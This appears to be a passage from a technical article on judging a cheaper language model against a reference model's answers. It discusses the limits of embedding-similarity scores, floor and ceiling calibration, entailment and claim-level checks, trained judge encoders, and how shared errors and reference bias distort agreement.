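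The rescaled scores are also an unfair measure of the four models. AskReddit questions invite opinions and anecdotes, so a good answer may resemble the summary very little. The baseline comes from pairs of single web sentences, but these scores compare a short answer with a longer summary in a different style, and these differences alone might lower the score. To find out how much of the 84% reflects agreement, one could score each answer against the summary for a different question. If those mismatched pairs scored about 83%, the models' answers would be barely closer to the right summary than to a wrong one.

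The scores carry some information about rank. Mistral came first on both cosine and BERTScore, and its lead of 1.54 points over Gemma on F1 was 0.91 standard deviations, which counts as a large effect. A gap that looks trivial on a scale from 0 to 100 can be substantial within the range of scores the encoder produces.

### Measuring the floor and the ceiling

A score is much easier to interpret alongside a floor and a ceiling computed with the same prompts and encoder. The floor is the score of an answer to a different prompt. The ceiling is the score of a second answer from the reference model to the same prompt.

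The retailer can calculate the floor from answers it already has. It compares the candidate's answer to each logged question with the reference model's answer to a different question, skipping pairs where two customers asked the same thing. This floor will probably be higher than the one from random web sentences, because all the answers are polite paragraphs about orders and refunds. That makes it the better comparison, since an answer can sound like a support agent's without answering the question.

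Measuring the ceiling requires running the reference model again, on all 2,000 questions or a random few hundred, with the settings customers get. The ceiling will usually be below 1, because the model's wording and sometimes its advice vary between runs. If the reference model is set to give nearly the same text every time, the ceiling will be close to 1, and a candidate that words things differently will score below it however good its answers are.

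With floor *F*, ceiling *C* and the candidate's average *S*, the candidate's position between them is

(*S* − *F*) / (*C* − *F*)

This is the rescaling formula with a floor and a ceiling measured on the task in place of *b* and 1. Here it is for two shops whose candidates both score 0.936, with invented figures:

| | Shop A | Shop B |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.876 | 0.920 |
| Ceiling | 0.951 | 0.970 |
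| Candidate | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| Position | 0.80 | 0.32 |

In shop B, every answer opens with the same greeting and ends with the same paragraph about the returns policy. This shared text raises all three scores, and the candidate's 0.936 is only a third of the way from the score for a wrong answer to the score for a repeat of the right one. Shop A's candidate has the same raw score but is much closer to being interchangeable with its reference model.

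A position of 0.80 describes how far the candidate's answers differ from the reference answers, compared with how far the reference model's answers differ from each other. It doesn't mean that the candidate has 80% of the reference model's quality. A candidate can also score above 1, the ceiling, without being better, just because its answers are less varied. Suppose the reference model tells 70% of customers to post the jacket back and 30% to bring it to a shop, at random. Two of its own answers agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, but a candidate that always tells customers to post the jacket agrees with it 70% of the time.

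The position is only useful if the floor and ceiling are far enough apart. In shop B, an error of 0.005 in the candidate's average moves its position by 0.10. Some encoders produce an even smaller gap. *ConSCompF* (2025), which presents a method for comparing language models by their outputs, compares a model with its quantized versions, copies that store the weights less precisely. With the first encoders the researchers tried, the scores differed too little to be useful, so they switched to one trained for sentence similarity.

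Another way to avoid relying on raw scores is to divide the difference between them by their standard deviation. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) reports how similar ten models' descriptions of the same fictional patient were under three kinds of prompt. The researchers scored the same 15,000 texts with two encoders. The second, a version of BGE-base, gave higher similarities throughout, but the three kinds of prompt ranked in the same order with both. The gap between the most and least detailed prompts was 1.52 standard deviations with the first encoder and 1.61 with the second. The researchers advise interpreting these effect sizes rather than the raw averages. This may be enough for a developer choosing between two candidate models, but a developer deciding whether the only candidate is good enough still needs the floor and the ceiling.

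### Fixed thresholds

Many evaluations use a round number as the threshold without measuring the floor or ceiling. Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath (2025), in *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*, tested whether impolite prompts make a model's answers longer without changing their quality. They sent GPT-4-Turbo polite and non-polite versions of 15,961 prompts and compared each pair of answers using the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The average cosine similarity was 0.78. They cite a convention that a cosine above 0.8 typically indicates a paraphrase and one between 0.7 and 0.8 indicates strong similarity, so they describe the answers as close to paraphrases.

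They trace the convention to Sentence-BERT's correlation with human ratings on a standard benchmark. A correlation can't supply a threshold, because it stays the same if every score is halved. Still, the convention is roughly right for this encoder. Tacheny tested all-MiniLM-L6-v2 on 1,379 pairs from the same benchmark, and pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of at least 0.699 on a scale from 0 to 1. But those pairs were mostly single sentences, whereas GPT-4-Turbo's answers averaged nearly 500 tokens.

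A ceiling would have been more informative than the convention. Politeness hardly matters if sending the same prompt twice gives answers with a cosine of 0.79, but it changes the answers a good deal if that cosine is 0.98. Alavi and colleagues have better evidence on quality from a separate experiment, in which 401 people each rated one answer on a seven-point scale. Answers to polite prompts averaged 5.26 and those to non-polite prompts 5.37, a difference that chance could easily explain.

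With other encoders, the 0.8 convention fails badly. Tacheny applied it to six of them, using the same 1,379 pairs:

| Encoder | Pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 | Share of these that people also rated at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| paraphrase-mpnet-base-v2 | 26.1% | 67.2% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 26.9% | 63.9% |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| e5-base-v2 | 82.6% | 29.6% |
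| gte-base | 84.5% | 29.0% |

The encoders in the last two rows ranked the pairs about as well as the others. If a team replaced all-mpnet-base-v2 with gte-base and kept its threshold, its pass rate would rise from 17.5% to 84.5% on the same texts.

Grofsky (2025) ran into this problem while evaluating AegisShield, a tool that uses a language model to list the ways an attacker could harm a computer system. Grofsky compared the tool's threats with threats written by experts and counted a cosine of 0.7 or more as a match. One encoder missed several obvious matches, and another gave abnormally high scores to threats with little in common. Developers trained both encoders for the dot product, so the warning from Steck and colleagues may apply. Grofsky chose a third encoder because its scores looked the most reliable, although its developers had deprecated it for producing low-quality embeddings.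 That choice may have been correct, but it means the number of matches depends on Grofsky's judgment as much as on the tool.

The threshold mattered more because a run succeeded if at least one of its threats matched an expert's. Grofsky ran the tool 30 times on each of 15 systems, and it produced over 8,000 threats in total, or about 18 per run. If an unrelated threat had a 5% chance of passing 0.7, and the chances were independent, then 1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 60% of runs would succeed with no real matches, which would meet Grofsky's requirement of more than 50%. The floor, here the share of unrelated threats that pass 0.7, would show whether this is a real concern.

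The same threshold can work for different encoders after calibration, which converts each encoder's cosines to a common scale. Tacheny used 5,749 sentence pairs rated by people to fit a rising curve for each encoder that converts a cosine into the expected human rating. On new pairs from the same benchmark, a calibrated threshold of 0.8 worked about equally well for all six encoders. Depending on the encoder, people had also rated 79% to 86% of the passing pairs at least 0.8.

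The curves did not carry over to other kinds of ratings. On two datasets where people had judged how related the sentences were, the calibrated scores were too low for every encoder. For all-mpnet-base-v2, calibration raised the average error on one dataset from 0.041 to about 0.11. The retailer would therefore need people to rate some of its own pairs of answers. Tacheny adds that a calibrated score estimates how similar people would find two texts, not the probability that a stored answer is correct for a new question.

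## Telling a paraphrase from an error

A similarity score with a floor, a ceiling and a calibrated threshold is still misleading if it ranks wrong answers above correct ones. The hardest case is a correct answer in new words against a fluent answer that copies the reference except for one decisive mistake. If *M* is the score, *r* the reference answer, *p* the correct rewording and *e* the answer with the error, a valid score must satisfy

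*M*(*r*, *p*) > *M*(*r*, *e*)

for nearly every such trio. Random scores would satisfy it half the time.

The table shows seven ways the retailer's candidate model could depart from a reference answer. The BERTScore and cosine entries are predictions based on how the scores work, not measurements. The last column gives the correct result of an entailment check, which tests whether each answer implies the other.

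| Difference | Reference answer | Candidate answer | Acceptable? | BERTScore | Whole-text cosine | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | You can return sale items. | You can't return sale items. | No | High: the other words match | High: same topic | Neither implies the other |
| Wrong number | Postage costs £5. | Postage costs £15. | No | High: numbers have similar vectors | High: same topic | Neither implies the other |
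| Swapped names | DHL delivers and UPS collects. | UPS delivers and DHL collects. | No | High: every word has a counterpart | High: same words in the average | Neither implies the other |
| Wrong unit | Refunds take 5 days. | Refunds take 5 weeks. | No | High: units have similar vectors | High: same topic | Neither implies the other |
| Missing warning | Spray the jacket outdoors, away from flames. | Spray the jacket outdoors. | No | Lower recall, high precision | Somewhat lower | Only the reference implies the other |
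| Invented addition | We'll refund the jacket. | We'll refund the jacket and send you a £10 voucher. | No | Lower precision, high recall | Somewhat lower | Only the candidate implies the other |
| Correct but terse | You can still return it, because you bought it 20 days ago and have 30 days. | You can still return it. | Yes | Lower recall, high precision | Somewhat lower | Only the reference implies the other |

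A valid measure should accept the terse answer and reject the other six. Both similarity scores will probably rank some of the wrong answers above the terse one, because swapping the couriers keeps every word of the reference, whereas the terse answer drops two thirds of it. Entailment separates the contradictions cleanly. But the answer without the warning and the terse answer look the same in all three columns, since each leaves out part of the reference. Telling them apart requires knowing that the customer needs the warning about flames and doesn't need the dates.

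### Damaged copies and rewordings

In *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, Hanna and Bojar (2021) ran the central test on translations from German. Each example had one faulty machine translation and two correct ones. A person wrote one correct translation independently and made the other by fixing the machine's output, so the fixed version shared most of its wording with the faulty one.

The result depended almost entirely on which correct translation served as the reference. With the independent translation as the reference, BERTScore ranked the fixed version above the faulty one in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of error. With the fixed version as the reference, it ranked the independent translation above the faulty one in 73% of cases when the error was words left in German, but in only 44% to 50% for the other six types, which is no better than guessing. BLEU did so in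 less than 13% of cases for every type.

Embedding similarity ranks a correct text above a faulty one when the error is the only difference between them, but it usually ranks a correct paraphrase below a faulty text that reuses the reference's wording.

This distinction explains why other tests give more favourable results. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, planted errors in human-written texts and checked whether the average score fell as they added more. BERTScore's F1 passed most of these tests, which included negated sentences and swapped names. But the tests compared each text with a damaged copy of itself, so a metric could pass even if it never ranked a rewording above an error.

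F1 failed to detect the error when He and colleagues cut off the ends of news summaries, because precision rose enough to cancel out the fall in recall. They suspect that different summaries of an article overlap more at the beginning than at the end, so cutting the end removes the tokens with the worst matches. They advise reporting precision and recall as well as F1, or giving recall more weight. The same advice applies to a retailer whose cheap model tends to stop early.

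How much a score falls matters as well as whether it falls. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, tested all-mpnet-base-v2 on a benchmark of translations with planted errors. Sensitivity here is a weighted measure of how far the error lowers the cosine:

| Change to the translation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Replaced by an unrelated translation | 0.98 |
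| Words shuffled | 0.20 |
| Negation | 0.14 |
| Name replaced | 0.12 |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 0.07 |
| Misspelling | 0.03 |
| Final punctuation mark removed | 0.02 |
| Number changed | 0.01 |

A wrong number lowered the score less than a missing full stop did. BERTScore was somewhat more sensitive to negations (0.21) and opposites (0.15) on the same benchmark.

### Current embedding models

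Newer and larger encoders still have trouble with numbers. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 questions about finance. One question asks who owns over 15% of a company. In the correct answer, an investor holds a 20% stake, and the wrong answer is identical except that the stake is 5%. A model passed if the question's embedding was closer to the correct answer than to the wrong one.

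Accuracy averaged 54% across the models and 18 ways of writing the numbers, compared with 50% for guessing. Models built from large language models averaged 56%, and older encoders averaged 51%. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 53.7% on whole numbers up to 999, but 71% when the answers contained single digits followed by the word "percentage". With four-digit numbers, the 13 models together did no better than chance.

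This task is harder than the retailer's in one respect. The embedding has to reflect that 20 is more than 15 and 5 isn't, whereas separating two answers that quote different prices only requires it to reflect that the prices differ. The results therefore can't show how far apart the embeddings of those two answers would be, but they do show that larger models still have the weakness.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) contains the closest recent equivalent of the central test. Frias wrote 20 statements and four variants of each. Two variants agreed with the original, one using mostly the same words and the other using new ones. The other two reversed or violated the original, again with one using mostly the same words and the other using new ones. Frias scored the 80 original-variant pairs with nine configurations of current encoders.

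AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen agreeing pair scores higher than a randomly chosen contradicting pair. Chance is 0.5, and 0 means that every contradiction scores higher than every agreement. The 80 pairs covered two tasks, giving 18 combinations of task and encoder configuration. When Frias compared contradictions that reused the original's words with agreements that used new ones, AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations and at most 0.04 in the rest.

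This comparison reflects how people usually write. A writer can reverse an instruction by changing or adding one or two words, but restating it faithfully replaces nearly all of its words. In Frias's texts, a natural reversal shared about 72% of its words with the original, while a full restatement shared about 6%.

When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared just as many words with the original, the two best encoders separated them with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. Their embeddings therefore reflect the difference between yes and no, but a change of wording usually moves an embedding further than a reversal does.

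Frias also tested software that relies on such scores. One system compares each rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if the cosine falls below 0.60. It caught none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One of these changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, and its cosine with the original was 0.96. LlamaIndex, a library for building applications on language models, includes a grader that by default marks an answer correct if the cosine is 0.8 or more. On Frias's pairs, it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the encoder.

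The test is small, with ten pairs for each combination of meaning and wording in each task. One person labelled all the pairs, and they come from a single project, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. The direction of the result agrees with Hanna and Bojar's much earlier result and with *PTEB* (2025), which found that paraphrasing the test sentences lowered embedding models' average scores on 18 of 20 benchmark datasets.

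A candidate model writes its own answers, so its mistakes will not always be near-copies of the reference answers. Near-copies are more likely if the developer trained the candidate on the reference model's logged answers, as Strassenburg and colleagues propose, because the candidate then learns to sound like the reference model even when it gets a fact wrong.

The retailer can run the central test on its own log. For each of 100 reference answers, someone writes a correct rewording and a copy with one serious error, then counts how often the rewording scores higher. This estimates how the score treats near-copies, which are the worst case. Testing whether the encoder responds to meaning at all requires a different design that holds the amount of rewording constant. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) does this by inserting either "not" or a harmless word at the same place in a sentence.

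### Dilution in long answers

Most of the tests so far used single sentences. In a long answer, the average over tokens dilutes an error much further.

Suppose a pharmacy's support bot writes 300 words about a cough syrup, or about 400 tokens. The candidate's answer is identical except that it gives the dose as 50 ml instead of 5 ml. If "50" matches "5" with a cosine of 0.7 and every other token matches perfectly, then precision, recall and F1 are all

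(399 × 1 + 0.7) / 400 = 0.99925

Now suppose that another candidate gives the correct dose in different words, and that its tokens have an average best match of 0.93. Its BERTScore is 0.93, so the answer with ten times the dose is ahead by about 0.07. The first candidate would need about 93 errors of the same size to fall as low as the correct answer:

(0.07 × 400) / 0.3 ≈ 93

Rescaling with a baseline of 0.831 changes the two scores to 0.996 and 0.59 but leaves them in the same order. Giving rare tokens more weight doesn't help much either. If the dose had five times the weight of every other token, the error would still lower the score by only 0.0037.

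Mean pooling makes the error smaller still. A token vector of length 1 that is replaced by one at a cosine of 0.7 moves by √(2 − 2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.77, so the mean of 400 vectors moves by 0.77 / 400 ≈ 0.0019. If the tokens have an average cosine of 0.5 with each other, the mean has a length of √0.5 ≈ 0.71. The angle between the old mean and the new one is then at most about 0.0019 / 0.71 ≈ 0.0027 radians, and its cosine is

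1 − 0.0027² / 2 ≈ 0.999996

Real drops will be larger than this, but they can still be smaller than the drop from a harmless edit. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with a 44-word sentence about grants that "may be available". Changing that phrase to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

He and colleagues' finding that errors lower the score is consistent with Frias's finding that a threshold fails to catch them. The wrong dose lowers BERTScore by less than a thousandth. Two correct answers can easily differ by several hundredths because of their wording, which is enough to hide the effect of the dose.

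### Errors that do lower the score

The argument for similarity scores is that many differences between two competent models' answers are harmless rewordings, which a score should largely ignore, and that serious failures are often obvious. Both points have some support.

In Anschütz and colleagues' test, sensitivity was 0.98 for an unrelated text, seven times the figure for a negation. Encoders learn mostly to recognise topic, so an answer to the wrong question should score near the bottom of the range. An empty answer has no tokens to match with the reference's. If a cheap model sometimes returns an error message, answers about shoes when the customer asked about a jacket, or switches to another language, the lowest scores in the log are a good place to look for these failures.

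BERTScore also catches many errors in word choice. On a set of translations with various grammatical difficulties, Hanna and Bojar found that it ranked a correct translation above the faulty ones 75.5% of the time, compared with 36.2% for BLEU. It always did so for ambiguous words and multi-word expressions, where an error usually produces a plainly different word. It did worst on punctuation and function words such as "or" and "not". Although some of these categories had very few examples, the comparison supports Zhang and colleagues, who argue that BERTScore handles difficult cases better than earlier measures.

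Hanna and Bojar also tested sentences from learners' essays that several editors had corrected. They compared one editor's corrected sentence with another editor's version, once fully corrected and once with one to five errors left in. The version with errors always had a lower average similarity, by 0.009 to 0.019. A developer comparing two versions of the same model that write in much the same style could detect an increase in errors this way.

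The retailer can therefore sort its 2,000 pairs by score and have someone read the lowest 50. Some will be terse but correct, but this is a quick way to find gross failures. Reading the highest 50 would be less productive, though some of the near-copies there may contain a wrong price.

### Better encoders and entailment checks

The simplest fix is to choose or train a better encoder. Anschütz and colleagues trained all-mpnet-base-v2 further on pairs of sentences, half of them negated and half paraphrased. Its sensitivity to negation rose from 0.14 to 0.65 and to opposites from 0.07 to 0.24. The training did little for most other kinds of error. Sensitivity to changed numbers rose only from 0.01 to 0.02, and sensitivity to replaced names fell from 0.12 to 0.04. The encoder's score on a standard benchmark for finding relevant documents also fell, from 43.1 to 36.1.

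Frias replaced the alarm system's encoder with one of the two that had done best on matched pairs, but the system still did no better than guessing on rewrites from a separate writing session.

An entailment model reads two answers together and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. If each implies the other, they mean the same. If the model judges correctly, it will find that "Postage costs £5" and "Postage costs £15" don't imply each other, however many words they share. In *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025) use entailment and contradiction scores to measure whether a model answers reworded questions consistently, and report that such measures match people's notions of consistency more closely than word overlap does.

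Entailment models make mistakes, and their accuracy can drop sharply on new material. Frias replaced the cosine with an entailment model and got an AUROC of 0.831 on the original set of rewrites, but only 0.533 on the set from a separate session. The second set had only 40 items, so that estimate is uncertain, with a range of 0.36 to 0.71. A developer should still test the model on material someone else wrote before relying on it.

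The check also takes more computation, because an entailment model has to be run on every pair of answers in both directions. The retailer's 2,000 questions would need 4,000 runs, which is manageable. Comparing eight answers to each question with one another, for example to measure how much the reference model varies, would take 56 runs per question, or 112,000 in total.

When sorting answers into groups with the same meaning, a model may match answer A with B and B with C, but not A with C. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work in comparing each new answer only with the first member of each existing group. This requires fewer comparisons, but the groups can then depend on the order of the answers.

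Even a perfect entailment model would be too strict for the retailer. It would reject the correct but terse answer, as well as advice to bring the jacket to a shop when the reference recommends posting it. Checking only that the reference implies the candidate would accept the terse answer, but it would also accept the answer that leaves out the warning about flames.

### Splitting answers into claims

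Long answers cause trouble for entailment models too. A model with a limit of 512 tokens can't take two 300-word answers together. It also gives one verdict for the whole pair, so a reader can't see which sentence caused a failure.

A developer can deal with both problems by having a language model split each answer into short claims, such as "The dose is 5 ml" and "Take it after meals". The entailment model then checks each claim against the other answer. A reference claim that the candidate's answer doesn't support is an omission, and a candidate claim that the reference doesn't support is an addition or an error.

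Scoring an answer by its share of supported claims greatly reduces dilution. If the 300-word answer contains 20 claims, the wrong dose lowers the score from 100% to 95%, whereas it lowered BERTScore by less than 0.1%. The developer can also skip averaging and reject any answer that contradicts the reference on a dose, a price or a warning.

With 20 claims in each answer, every question takes 40 entailment checks. The retailer's log takes 80,000, and its 4,000 answers must first be split into claims. Splitting also introduces errors. "You can return it if you haven't worn it" may become "You can return it", which loses the condition, and a claim such as "It takes five days" is useless if the reader can't tell what "it" refers to. Somebody also has to decide which claims are essential in order to tell the missing warning from the harmless omission, because an entailment model can't determine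 this from the two answers alone.

### An encoder trained to predict correctness

Another option is to keep the encoder, which takes little compute to run, but train it to predict the probability that an answer is correct. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) did this in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, giving an encoder the question, the candidate answer and the reference answer together.

For training data, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues collected answers to English benchmark questions from 36 open models with between 135 million and 70 billion parameters. The benchmarks covered multiple-choice questions, questions about a given passage, and mathematics problems. A large language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, labelled each answer as correct or incorrect. Eleven people checked a sample of 3,212 answers, and their labels agreed with Nemotron's 97.5% of the time. The researchers then trained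 EuroBERT, an encoder with 210 million parameters, on about a million labelled examples, which took about 20 hours of GPU time.

They compared the result with the usual automatic method, which extracts the final answer by a fixed pattern and matches it against the reference. The figures are percentages of answers for which each method agreed with the label:

| Task | Pattern and matching | Trained encoder | Trained encoder without the question |
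|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8 | 97.7 | 97.3 |
| Questions about a passage | 73.0 | 89.2 | 84.2 |
| Mathematics | 87.3 | 93.9 | 93.9 |

The encoder did about as well as general language models up to 70 times its size. It took about 200 milliseconds per answer on a laptop processor, so it could grade the retailer's 2,000 answers in under seven minutes. It also did well on benchmarks it hadn't trained on, with 98.6% on one multiple-choice set and 88.2% on each of two sets of questions about passages. Similarity scores don't use the question, and removing it from the encoder's input lowered performance most on passages, by five points.

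Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did not test BERTScore, so the gain over it is unknown. They did test BLEURT, an older encoder-based score that its developers trained on human ratings of translations, and its accuracy was often far below 50%. BLEURT agreed with 23.8% of the labels on one benchmark where the models had answered 76.2% of the questions correctly, and with 15.1% on another where they had answered 84.9% correctly. Marking every answer wrong would give the same figures, so BLEURT's scores were probably almost all below the cut-off of 0.5. A different cut-off might have given a much better result.

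Questions about a passage are the closest of the three tasks to customer support, and there the trained encoder disagreed with one label in nine. The labels contain errors too. If *A* is the agreement with the machine's labels and *ρ* the agreement between those labels and people, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues estimate the agreement with people as

(2*ρ* − 1)*A* + 1 − *ρ* = 0.95 × 0.892 + 0.025 ≈ 0.872

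At that rate, the encoder would misjudge about 250 of the retailer's 2,000 answers. Its accuracy also depends on the format of the answers. The main version was trained on answers that ended in a fixed phrase, and its accuracy on passages fell to 84.3% when answers could take any form. A version trained on free-form answers reached 91.6%.

More seriously, the encoder's training may not fit the retailer's task. Every benchmark question had a short answer that was either right or wrong, and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues leave summaries and other open-ended writing to future work. They told the labelling model to judge only the final answer and disregard any explanation, so an answer with the correct dose and an invented claim about side effects would count as correct. To catch a missing warning, the retailer would have to label its own examples by its own rules and train on those. Using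 the encoder also means assuming the reference is correct, which is reasonable for benchmarks with known answers but not for unchecked answers from an expensive model.

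## When the reference model's answer is the standard

Suppose the retailer's expensive model gives customers the wrong returns policy: 14 days to send a jacket back, when the shop allows 30. Nobody has checked the logged answers, so "14 days" becomes the standard. A candidate model then scores higher for repeating the mistake than for correctly answering "30 days".

A correct reference answer can distort the score too, because a candidate loses points for different but equally good advice, such as recommending a shop instead of the post.

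A candidate scores too high when it copies the reference model's mistakes, and too low when it corrects them or gives a good alternative answer. The penalty for a good alternative is probably the largest for any single answer, because similarity scores change more with new wording than with a changed number. The average score doesn't show whether the candidate gained or lost more from these errors.

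### What agreement implies about accuracy

For questions with one right answer, simple arithmetic gives the limits of what agreement can reveal. Let *r* be the share of questions that the reference model answers correctly, and *a* the share on which both models give the same answer. Wherever they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so their accuracy can differ only because of the remaining 1 − *a*. At worst, the reference model was right on all of those questions and the candidate was wrong. At best, it was the other way round. The candidate's accuracy *c* therefore satisfies

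*r* − (1 − *a*) ≤ *c* ≤ *r* + (1 − *a*)

and can't fall below 0 or rise above 1. If *r* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.9, the candidate's accuracy is somewhere between 0.7 and 0.9. For 2,000 questions, that covers all of these cases:

| | Worst case | Equal accuracy | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,400 | 1,500 | 1,600 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 400 | 300 | 200 |
| Only the reference model right | 200 | 100 | 0 |
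| Only the candidate right | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Candidate's accuracy | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

When *r* is larger than *a*, the upper limit tightens to 1 − (*r* − *a*). If *r* = 0.95 and *a* = 0.90, then on at least 5% of all questions the reference model was right and the candidate disagreed with it, so the candidate's accuracy can't exceed 0.95.

When *a* is larger than *r*, the candidate must give the same wrong answer as the reference model on at least *a* − *r* of the questions. In the table, that is 10% of the questions, or half of the reference model's mistakes. A candidate that agreed with this reference model 98% of the time would have to repeat at least nine in ten of its mistakes. A candidate that made no mistakes would agree with it only 80% of the time.

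To find out which model is more accurate, the retailer needs a person to check only the 200 questions where the models disagree, because the models do equally well wherever they agree. This gives the difference in accuracy but not the accuracy of either model, because both could be wrong on any of the other 1,800 questions.

The worst case is unlikely if the candidate is a compressed copy of the reference model. Dutta and colleagues compressed Llama 2 70B to 4 bits and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Only 5.0% of the original's correct answers changed, compared with 13.2% of its incorrect ones, because the original's confidence was usually lower when it was wrong. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) builds on this pattern by treating disagreement between two compressed copies as a possible sign that an answer is wrong. A candidate from another developer might not follow this pattern.

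The bound also requires a count of matching answers, which a similarity score doesn't supply.

### Mistakes that models share

Copied mistakes would be a minor problem if models rarely made the same ones. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often they do. They start from the agreement that chance alone would produce. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, independently of each other, will both be right on 81% of questions. An existing measure called error consistency corrects for this:

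*k* = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Here "observed" is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and "expected" is the same share for independent models. For the equal-accuracy case in the table, the expected share is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 and the observed share is 0.90, so *k* = 0.22 / 0.32 ≈ 0.69. Goel and colleagues' version also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

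They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend. On one set of benchmarks, two related Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, matched on more than 99% of theirs. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

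Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked 15 open models to judge whether statements were true. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, up to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false. If the models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false statements, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

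*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Two models with error rates of 10% and 5% will both be wrong on 0.5% of questions if their errors are independent, and on 5% if the weaker model gets wrong every question the better one does. Agreement therefore becomes much weaker evidence that an answer is correct as the errors become more correlated.

Choosing a candidate from a different model family helped only slightly with this problem. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgments from their internal activations, both models accepted 9.8% of the false statements in same-family pairs and 8.9% in different-family pairs. With another way of reading the activations, the different-family pairs did slightly worse.

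Gorbett and colleagues also give a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The retailer could ask both models to judge "A jacket bought 20 days ago can be returned" and, separately, "A jacket bought 20 days ago can't be returned". If both models accept both statements, they have certainly made the same mistake. But if both models put the limit at 14 days, they will reject the first statement and accept the second. Those answers are consistent, so the check would miss the error in the retailer's log.

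### Prompts with many good answers

Open-ended prompts have no single right answer, so the bound doesn't apply, and even the reference model's own answers may differ from one another. In *Are all LLMs the same?*, Kayser-Bril (2025) asked models from three companies for lists of 200 dates in world history and collected over 70,000 events. Two ChatGPT lists had an average of 18 events in common out of 100, while a ChatGPT list and a Gemini list had 14. If one ChatGPT list were the standard, a Gemini list would score low, but a second ChatGPT list would score only slightly higher.

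Cosine similarity between whole texts can hide such differences. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts. In its best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, which appeared to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 2026) point out that the original researchers compared these similarities with those between answers to unrelated prompts, which have a median cosine of about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. These pairs had a median cosine of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, the level the original paper had treated as convergence. Some of the similarity was real, since the original same-prompt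 pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. The word "river" also appeared in 80.5% of the time metaphors in Schaeffer and colleagues' own data.

For open-ended tasks, answers to other prompts set too low a floor. Suppose that floor is 0.11 and the reference model's repeat answers have an average cosine of 0.85, which is the ceiling. A candidate whose ideas are all different might still score 0.71, or (0.71 − 0.11) / (0.85 − 0.11) = 0.81 of the way from the floor to the ceiling. A better floor uses answers to the same prompt that a person has judged to differ in substance.

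When the reference model's answer is the standard, high and low scores are both hard to interpret. An answer can score 0.71 because its idea is better or worse than the reference model's, and we can't tell which from the reference answer alone.

### Reference bias in machine translation

Translation researchers encountered this problem long before anyone compared chatbots, because a sentence has many good translations and a test set usually contains only one. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) studied the effect in English-to-German translation in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*. Human translators often keep the word order and sentence structure of the original, which produces a recognisable style called translationese. A score based on such references rewards systems that translate in the same style.

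Freitag and colleagues asked linguists to reword the reference translations as much as possible without changing the meaning. They then compared three systems: one that was trained only on pairs of translated sentences, and two that used additional German text to produce more natural German.

| | Translated pairs only | With automatic post-editing | With back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating (0–100) | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
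| BLEU, ordinary reference | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, reworded reference | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

The system that people liked least scored highest against the ordinary reference. Scoring against the reworded reference put all three systems in the order people preferred, although the gaps were small and the scores were far lower. Many of the matches behind high BLEU scores came from stock phrases such as the German for "he said".

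BERTScore had the same bias. When Freitag and colleagues replaced the ordinary references with reworded ones, its rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.78 to 0.82 on 22 systems from a 2019 competition and from 0.80 to 0.90 on systems from the previous year. Human raters had judged the reworded 2019 references slightly less accurate than the originals (81.8 compared with 85.3 out of 100), so the most accurate reference isn't necessarily the best one for scoring.

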